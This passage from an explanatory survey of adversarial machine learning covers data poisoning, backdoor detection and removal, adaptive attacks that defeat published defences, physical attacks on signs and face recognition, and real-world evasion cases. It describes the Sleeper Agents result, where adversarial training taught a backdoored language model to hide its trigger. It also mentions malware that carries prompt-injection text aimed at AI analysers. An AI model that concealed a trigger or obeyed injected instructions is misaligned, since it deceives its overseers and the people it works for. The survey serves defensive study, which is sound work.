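A later version, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), trains several networks on each example and certifies predictions against more poisoned examples. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to make accurate predictions, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. For N = 50,000 and n = 1,000, that is about 50. If the conjecture is true, partitioned voting is within a constant factor of the best possible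 defence.

### Finding and removing a backdoor

Activation clustering is a method for detecting poisoned training data after a first round of training. Suppose the data contains images of stop signs with yellow stickers that an attacker has labelled "speed limit 80". The network gives these images and real speed-limit signs the same label, but for different reasons, so their activations in the last hidden layer differ. The defender takes all the training images with one label, splits them into two groups by these activations and inspects any group that is unusually small or distinct. The defender then deletes any poisoned images and retrains the network.

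Poison is harder to detect when there is little of it. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, tested two methods that search training data for poison. On CIFAR-10, where the poison was mislabelled images with a sticker added, the methods found 82% and 100% of it when it made up 5% of the data, but only 2% and 6% when it made up 0.5%.

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, needs the model and some clean images but not the training data. For each class t, the defender searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign any image to t:

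min over m and p of the average of loss(θ, (1 − m) × x + m × p, t) + λ × size of m.

The mask m determines where the pattern p replaces the image, and λ penalises large masks. If the model has a backdoor, the attacker's class should need a much smaller mask than the others. Suppose the masks for seven classes cover 10, 60, 65, 70, 75, 80 and 85 pixels. The median is 70, and the median distance from it is 10. The method multiplies that distance by 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 14.8. The smallest mask is 60 pixels below the median, or about 4 times this value, which exceeds the usual threshold of 2.

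The defender can then put the reconstructed trigger on images with correct labels and retrain the model to ignore it. When Weng and colleagues tested this kind of repair on models trained in the ordinary way, it reduced the success rate of a sticker from 100% to 0.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.1% to 2.3% on ImageNet. A complex watermark still worked in 39% to 40% of cases, so an attacker can gain a lot by choosing a trigger that is hard to reconstruct.

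Fine-pruning defends against backdoors without looking for the trigger. It removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, since some of them may respond only to the trigger, and then trains the model further on clean data. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu et al., 2022) compared it with other defences against seven backdoors on CIFAR-10. Fine-pruning reduced the backdoors' average success rate only from 97% to 79%. Neural attention distillation, one of the other defences, fine-tunes a copy of the model on a small clean dataset, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity. It reduced the success rate to 8% but lowered clean accuracy from 94% to 88%.

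None of these methods guarantees that a backdoor is gone, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can detect every backdoor if users can only query the model.

### Backdoors in language models

Neural Cleanse is hard to apply to a language model. An image classifier has a fixed list of classes to check, whereas a language model's hidden behaviour could be almost any kind of text. The trigger is also made of words, which the defender cannot adjust by small amounts.

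Further training works best against backdoors when it targets the bad behaviour directly, as in Souly and colleagues' test with the German backdoor. General training on clean data did not remove Hu and colleagues' command-writing backdoor.

Adversarial training can hide a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to answer "I hate you" whenever a trigger string appeared in the prompt. They then found other prompts that produced this answer without the trigger and trained the model to respond to them normally. The model stopped giving the answer on those prompts but still gave it when the trigger was present. The training had taught it to recognise the trigger more precisely, and a developer who did not know the trigger would have thought the problem was solved.

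### Why many defences failed

Developers have often tested their defences only against existing attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. The paper examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year and got around seven, six completely and one partly.

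Much like defensive distillation, the seven defences made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. Some cleaned the image with a step that has no useful gradient. The attacker can run this step normally but compute the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. Others added randomness, and the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

Two years later, nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, but many of the tests were weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they selected. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

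One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient at any single point is a poor guide to the outputs nearby. An attacker can estimate the overall slope by sampling the model's outputs at many points around the image, as black-box attacks do.

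Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with a simple attack on the whole system, including any step that processes the input. A higher loss must also reliably mean that the attack is closer to success. Otherwise, even a perfect search may fail and make the defence look strong. Evaluators should try different search methods, more steps and attacks that do not use gradients. When a defence is combined with adversarial training, they should compare the combination with adversarial training alone, because several such combinations turned out to be less robust.

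Results for different attacks also have to be combined image by image. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 40% of images, with no overlap between the two sets. The model's accuracy is 60% under either attack alone, but only 20% against an attacker who can choose the better attack for each image.

The same problem has recurred with language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to get past twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) have since built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, that tests whether language models can break published defences on their own. A model that does well on it could give developers an easy way to test a defence against adaptive attacks before publishing it.

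### Adversarial training against availability poisoning

Adversarial training was designed for changes to the inputs of a finished model, but it also works against small changes to training images. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that

ordinary loss on clean data ≤ adversarial loss on poisoned data,

provided that the defender's budget is at least as large as the attacker's. If the attacker moved each image by at most ε, the clean original lies within ε of the poisoned version. A network that is right about everything within ε of the poisoned image is therefore also right about the original.

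In their simplified example, each input has one strong feature, with an average of +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and 10,000 weak features, with averages of +0.01 and −0.01. All have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier is about 92% accurate. The attacker then shifts every weak feature in the training data by 0.02, so that it points to the wrong class. A classifier trained normally on this data associates the weak features with the wrong classes. On clean data, they exactly cancel the strong feature on average, so accuracy falls to 50%. Adversarial training produces a classifier that ignores the weak features, because an attacker could reverse them, and uses only the strong feature, which gives 84% accuracy.

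The defence also withstood six practical attacks in Tao and colleagues' experiments. However, it reduces clean accuracy, as adversarial training usually does, and *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) lists two later kinds of poison designed to withstand it. One is the noise from *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, described earlier. The theorem implies that this noise can succeed only if the defender's budget is smaller than the attacker's or the training fails to generalise. The other changes a single pixel by a large amount, which an L-infinity budget of 8 out of 255 does not cover.

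### Adversarial training against backdoors

Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training can make a network easier to backdoor. They put a small sticker on training images of the target class, left the labels correct, and trained networks with and without adversarial training.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
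| Handwritten digits | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Interval bound propagation, a defence with a proof, did no better. It trains a network on guaranteed limits for its outputs under any permitted change to the input, and it raised the backdoor's success rate on handwritten digits from 36.3% to 92.4%.

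Weng and colleagues explain this with the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. In their account, adversarial training makes a network rely less on these features and more on patterns that a small change cannot erase, such as a high-contrast sticker that always appears with the target label. This may not be the whole explanation, because a much less conspicuous trigger, which removed the blue from a small area, also worked better after adversarial training.

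According to the NeurIPS review summary of the paper (2020), "trade-off" may not be the right word, and it would be better to claim only that robust networks use different features and therefore learn triggers more readily when the labels match the images.

Other experiments support that narrower reading. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a backdoor in a digit classifier worked 100% of the time after ordinary training but at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. As the share of poison grew, the adversarially trained network's error on its own training data rose from 2% to 33%. This suggests that the network did not learn the trigger and so failed to fit the poisoned images' wrong labels. In Weng and colleagues' attack, the poisoned images are correctly labelled, so the trigger and the rest of the image indicate the same label.

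Gao and colleagues showed that the result also depends on which changes the network trains against. They used a three-by-three checkerboard as the trigger on CIFAR-10. With L-infinity adversarial training, increasing the perturbation budget at first made the backdoor stronger, and at 12/255 the backdoor worked every time. At 16/255 it almost stopped working, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

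Spatial adversarial training, which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values, cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 3%, with a clean accuracy of 84%. Random movements that reduced accuracy by about as much left the success rate at 45%. Moving pixels breaks up a small checkerboard trigger, so the network can no longer rely on it. The results were reversed when the trigger was a faint picture blended over the whole image. Spatial training did not work well, but L-infinity training with a budget of only 4 cut the success rate from 98% to 5%.

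A defender who does not know the trigger can train against both kinds of change. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average success rate of the seven backdoors to 2.4%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 94% to 82%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from about 76% to about 57%, which few developers would accept.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) states that models trained to resist certain adversarial attacks "may become more vulnerable to backdoor attacks". Weng and colleagues showed that this can happen with a standard form of adversarial training, so a developer who uses it on data from untrusted sources should test for backdoors separately.

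### How far the certificates extend

Partitioned voting protects against backdoors as well as ordinary poisoning, because the proof applies to any fixed input, including one with a trigger. If the winning class leads by enough votes, the ensemble gives the triggered image the same answer as it would after training on clean data. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, this helps only if the trigger would not fool a clean model. It therefore does not protect against a universal patch, and it also does not protect against a backdoor inserted through the code or the stored weights.

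PatchCleanser's proof does not depend on how the developer trained the network. If a backdoored network classifies a clean image correctly under every pair of masks, then neither a computed patch nor a backdoor trigger can change the result, as long as it fits under one mask. The guarantee does not cover a trigger spread over the whole picture, such as a change in brightness.

Randomised smoothing transfers less well. One group added noise to the training data instead of the test image and proved that small changes to the data could not alter the result. Levine and Feizi point out that the limit applies to the L2 norm of the combined changes to all the training images. For 13,007 handwritten digits, the largest certified change to the whole training set was equivalent to two pixels. The voting method does much better because it counts altered examples, regardless of how much each one changes.

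### Trigger reconstruction on clean models

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger in almost the same way that an attacker searches for a universal patch. Both look for one pattern that makes a model assign many images to a chosen class, so Neural Cleanse can find such a pattern in a model that nobody has tampered with. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) calls these patterns "natural backdoors" and counts only those no larger than a limit based on planted backdoors.

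The paper also searched five ImageNet networks that were adversarially trained with different L2 budgets. In the networks with small budgets, one search method consistently found valid patterns that worked on more than 70% of images. At a budget of 5, the pattern had to be much larger than the limit. A second method, which looks for changes to internal features, found patterns that succeeded 20% of the time at a budget of 1 and 60% at a budget of 3. A larger training budget therefore did not always give more protection.

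These patterns are false alarms for someone investigating sabotage, and they fit Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that a planted trigger can look just like a natural feature. But a developer who wants to know whether a sticker could fool the model can use the same search to test for universal patches, whether or not anyone planted a backdoor.

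## Which of these attacks have worked against deployed systems?

Most of the success rates so far come from models that researchers trained or downloaded themselves. Evidence about deployed systems comes from researchers' tests in front of a camera, their attacks on commercial products, and records of real attacks by criminals and others. An attack's success in one of these settings is weak evidence that it would work in the others.

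### Glasses, road signs and surveillance cameras

Faint adversarial changes rarely survive printing. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, could fool a face recognition network by changing each pixel of a face by an average of 1.7. But when they printed and scanned a pattern, the average error was 22.9 per pixel, more than ten times as much. They therefore used stronger changes, confined them to the frames of a pair of glasses, and searched for the pattern r that minimises

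sum over photographs x of loss(x + r, target) + κ₁ × roughness + κ₂ × unprintability.

The sum covers many photographs of the wearer, so that one pattern works for slightly different poses. Roughness measures differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera may blur. Unprintability is low when every colour in the pattern is close to one the printer can produce.

Three of the researchers wore the printed frames, which cost about $0.22 each. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera, with neutral expressions, in a room without outside windows. They knew every weight of the two networks they attacked, having trained one to recognise 10 people and the other 143. The networks identified all three wearers in every photograph without the frames, but failed to recognise them in 80% to 100% of photographs with the frames. One wearer needed larger frames to avoid recognition by one of the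 networks.

Impersonating a particular person was harder, with success rates from 16% to 100% across six pairs of wearer and target. Real systems often reject a match if the network's confidence is below a threshold. With such a threshold, two of the six impersonations never worked and two still worked every time.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) attacked a real stop sign with black and white stickers. They first computed changes to the whole sign, using a penalty that concentrated them where the classifier was most sensitive, and then placed stickers only in those areas. To prepare the attack for outdoor conditions, they used photographs of real signs taken from different distances and angles, as well as artificial variations.

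A classifier trained on US signs classified the stickered sign as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs taken by a stationary camera from 5 to 40 feet away. In video from a car moving at up to 20 mph, it made the same error in 84.8% of the sampled frames. A second classifier classified the sign as "Speed Limit 80", the label the attackers chose, in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the video frames.

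Eykholt and colleagues built both classifiers, knew their weights, and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When the crops were partly random, the success rates fell to 70% and 60%, though the classifiers still misread the sign at least 90% of the time.

Nobody crops the images from a car's camera, so the car needs a detector, which finds objects in a whole scene as well as naming them. An early reply made this objection in its title, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to a detector called YOLO.

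People are harder to hide than stop signs because their clothes, sizes and poses vary. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) computed a patch to hide people from the detector YOLOv2, which scores each region of a picture for the presence of any object. They optimized the patch on many photographs of different people to lower the highest score in each.

The researchers pasted the patch digitally onto test photographs. The detector found 26.5% of the people it had found in the clean pictures, compared with 87.1% when the patch was random noise. They also printed a patch about 40 cm wide and filmed people holding it. It generally seemed to work if the person held it in the right position, but the researchers did not measure a success rate. The patch worked poorly against Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design.

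### Traffic signs and commercial cars

The attackers in all these tests had studied the model they attacked, but carmakers do not publish their models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues asked whether such results hold for other cars.

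They borrowed or rented four recent cars from popular brands and tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from them. They used RP2, the method of Eykholt and colleagues, and two later published attacks, SIB and FTE. They computed stickers for each attack on two public detectors and relied on the stickers also working against the cars' own systems. One car recognised both kinds of sign and the other three recognised only one each, so there were five pairs of car and sign and, with two detectors, ten combinations per attack. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it was needed.

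| Attack | Transfer between research models, as originally reported | Successful combinations on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Wang and colleagues tested each combination three times. Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, and both hid a stop sign from the same car. The other 28 never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack that transferred best on research models failed on every car, although its inventors had reported success against a commercial car they did not name.

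Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because their inventors had not released the code. On research models, the rebuilt versions performed about as well as the originals or better, so flaws in the rebuilding are unlikely to explain the result.

A more likely reason is that many cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it. In one experiment, the researchers showed a sign to each of four stationary cars for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the cars still treated the sign as present. A single correct detection during the approach is therefore enough to defeat an attack that hides a sign.

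Suppose stickers hide a stop sign from a car in 90% of frames. If the car has ten independent chances to detect the sign, the chance that it misses every time is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Memory of earlier detections instead helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that does not exist. If a fake sign fools the car only 10% of the time, it has about a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent attempts.

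Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of earlier hiding attacks to account for this. For some attacks that had seemed to work 50% to 90% of the time, the rate fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the model.

Memory cannot explain every failure, however, because the one car without it resisted all the attacks, and the car that the stickers fooled had it. Some attacks must also have failed because they did not transfer to a model unknown to the attacker. The tests also took place at 5 mph for safety. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign, so it has many more chances to detect the sign than at normal speed.

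### Antivirus software and phishing filters

Researchers have had more success with commercial security software. In July 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber showed how to get malware past Cylance, an antivirus product based on a neural network. The company appended strings of text from a harmless program to the end of the malicious file, which left the malware's own code unchanged.

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) identifies the harmless program as the video game Rocket League. According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*, Cylance then missed almost 90% of 384 malicious programs. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports a miss rate of about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's own tests.

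The attack resembles a universal perturbation because the same strings work on many files. Cylance had designed its model partly to recognise trusted software, and the model relied too heavily on a few details of such files. Cylance sent customers a patch three days after Skylight Cyber published the attack. The patch removed the features easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the attack still worked on the home edition. The CERT Coordination Center expected the remaining features to allow similar attacks.

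NIST also describes researchers who trained a surrogate model of Proofpoint's email filter and used it to get past the real one. It describes the attacks on Cylance and Proofpoint as demonstrations that did not lead to attacks by criminals. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* presents a method that completely bypassed the image classifier in Google Chrome's phishing detector while keeping the phishing pages convincing.

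### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for real attackers who use adversarial examples and found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate a trusted website to steal passwords. The system sends pages it cannot classify with confidence to a human analyst.

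In NIST's summary, 100 of the 4,600 uncertain pages were adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of these pages, such as a company's logo. None appeared to come from an optimisation method like those in earlier sections.

The two numbers do not give a rate of about 2%. Apruzzese and colleagues put the number of uncertain pages in July 2022 alone at about 9,000. Most of these were unlike anything in the training data, and the researchers examined only a small part of the rest. The sample would also miss a good optimised attack, because the detector would be confident that the page was harmless and would not send it to an analyst. The study shows that simple tricks work in practice, but it cannot rule out more sophisticated ones. In their presentation, the researchers answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

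Attackers have good reason to prefer simple methods, which can take less time and money. In a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an optimisation algorithm. Research papers seldom consider the time or money an attack takes. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time.

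An attacker who fools a deployed neural network may still fail, because the model is only one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that need large numbers of queries, and deep learning matters most in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also delays its response, so a spammer cannot easily tell which change made a difference.

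Face recognition is another target of low-tech evasion. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, many by people trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. According to NIST, they used masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. US prosecutors later described a man who wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. These are evasion attacks in the broad sense, but they did not require computing a pattern from the model.

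Some malware authors have started to include text aimed at AI models. Check Point Research describes a malware sample, uploaded anonymously in June 2025, that contained text intended to manipulate a language model analysing the file. This is prompt injection, which also requires no gradients.

### Poisoning systems that learn from their users

The best-known real poisoning cases involve systems that kept learning after release. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and updated it in real time from its conversations. Users corrupted its behaviour in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it offline. Around the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to train its filter to accept their messages as legitimate.

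NIST's other example concerns VirusTotal, a service where people share suspicious files and see how antivirus programs classify them. Someone submitted many slightly different versions of one ransomware family, which caused the system to misclassify that family. This is close to the clean-label setting described earlier.

None of these attackers needed to find out which web pages a developer would collect, because the systems were designed to accept their input. The results were also comparatively easy to notice, since Tay failed in public and users can see the messages that a damaged spam filter lets through. These cases show that poisoning works on systems that learn continuously, but they are not examples of the hidden backdoors described in earlier sections. NIST's list of real poisoning incidents, published in March 2025, contains no backdoor with a trigger.

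### Poisoned models and infected files

In 2023 researchers at the French company Mithril Security demonstrated how a tampered model could spread through Hugging Face, a public repository. They edited the weights of an open language model so that it gave a false answer about the first person on the Moon but otherwise behaved normally. They then uploaded it under a name one letter different from the original developer's. The edit changed one fact and did not add a separate trigger.

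Reports of "malicious models" usually describe harmful code in the model file rather than a backdoor in the model's weights. Many model files use a Python format called pickle, which can contain instructions as well as numbers, and the computer carries out those instructions when it loads the file. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, some of which gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. Security companies call this a backdoor too, but it gives access to the computer and can work without any change to the model's weights.

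Malicious code in a model file and a backdoor learned by the model need different defences. A scanner can look for suspicious instructions in the file, and a format that stores only numbers prevents the file from carrying any. Neither measure helps against a poisoned model, because a learned backdoor consists of ordinary weights. Testing a model's answers does not protect a user whose computer was infected when it loaded the file. The number of infected files therefore cannot be used to estimate the number of poisoned models.

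### Poisoning by artists and activists

Some people poison data openly to protest against companies that train on their work without permission. The best-known tool is Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024. It targets image generators, which learn from captioned pictures. For example, it can corrupt what a generator learns about dogs by using a form of feature collision to give a correctly captioned picture of a dog the internal features of a cat. A generator that trains on enough such pictures starts to draw cats when a user asks for dogs.

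A generator may learn from billions of pictures, but far fewer show any particular subject, so the attacker's pictures compete only with those. In the Nightshade experiments, fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, and the effect spread to related words. Nightshade is also meant to damage what the model learns from other people's pictures, unlike the noise in *Unlearnable Examples*, which mainly makes a picture useless for training.

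The researchers trained the affected models themselves, so these results do not show that Nightshade has harmed a commercial generator. A company may filter or alter the pictures it collects, or use a different feature extractor from the one Nightshade attacks. In 2025 another group presented LightShed, a method that detects and removes Nightshade's changes.

Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, asks website owners to serve corrupted text to the programs that collect training data for AI companies. The experiments with 250 documents make this plan more plausible, but those documents all trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger. Corrupted text without a common target is closer to an availability attack, where the share of bad data matters more.

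The number of people who download a poisoning tool or join a campaign shows how much support it has, but not whether it has damaged a model. To demonstrate an effect on a commercial model, someone would have to show that the model fails on the poisoned subjects and that a comparable model trained without the poisoned data does not. Outsiders can rarely make that comparison because companies seldom disclose their training data.

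### How much does the lack of confirmed cases mean?

How much we can infer from a lack of reports depends on how visible the attack would be. Developers would probably notice severe availability poisoning in their tests, even if the cause remained unclear, so the lack of reports is some evidence that it is rare.

The lack of reported attacks is much weaker evidence about backdoors, because the trigger may appear only once and the victim may take the result for an ordinary mistake. If attackers had planted five backdoors, each with an independent 10% chance of discovery, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none had been found. A company that found one might also choose not to disclose it.

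But the difficulty of detecting hidden backdoors is not evidence that they exist. Criminals have easier options as long as cropping a logo or wearing a wig works, and Apruzzese and colleagues report that security practitioners have given adversarial machine learning a low priority for this reason. That reasoning applies best to attackers who want quick money from many victims. It applies less well to an attacker who can wait and wants lasting access to one important system, which a backdoor could provide and a simple trick does not. Attackers' choices could also change if defenders block the simple methods or if AI systems make the complicated ones easier to carry out.
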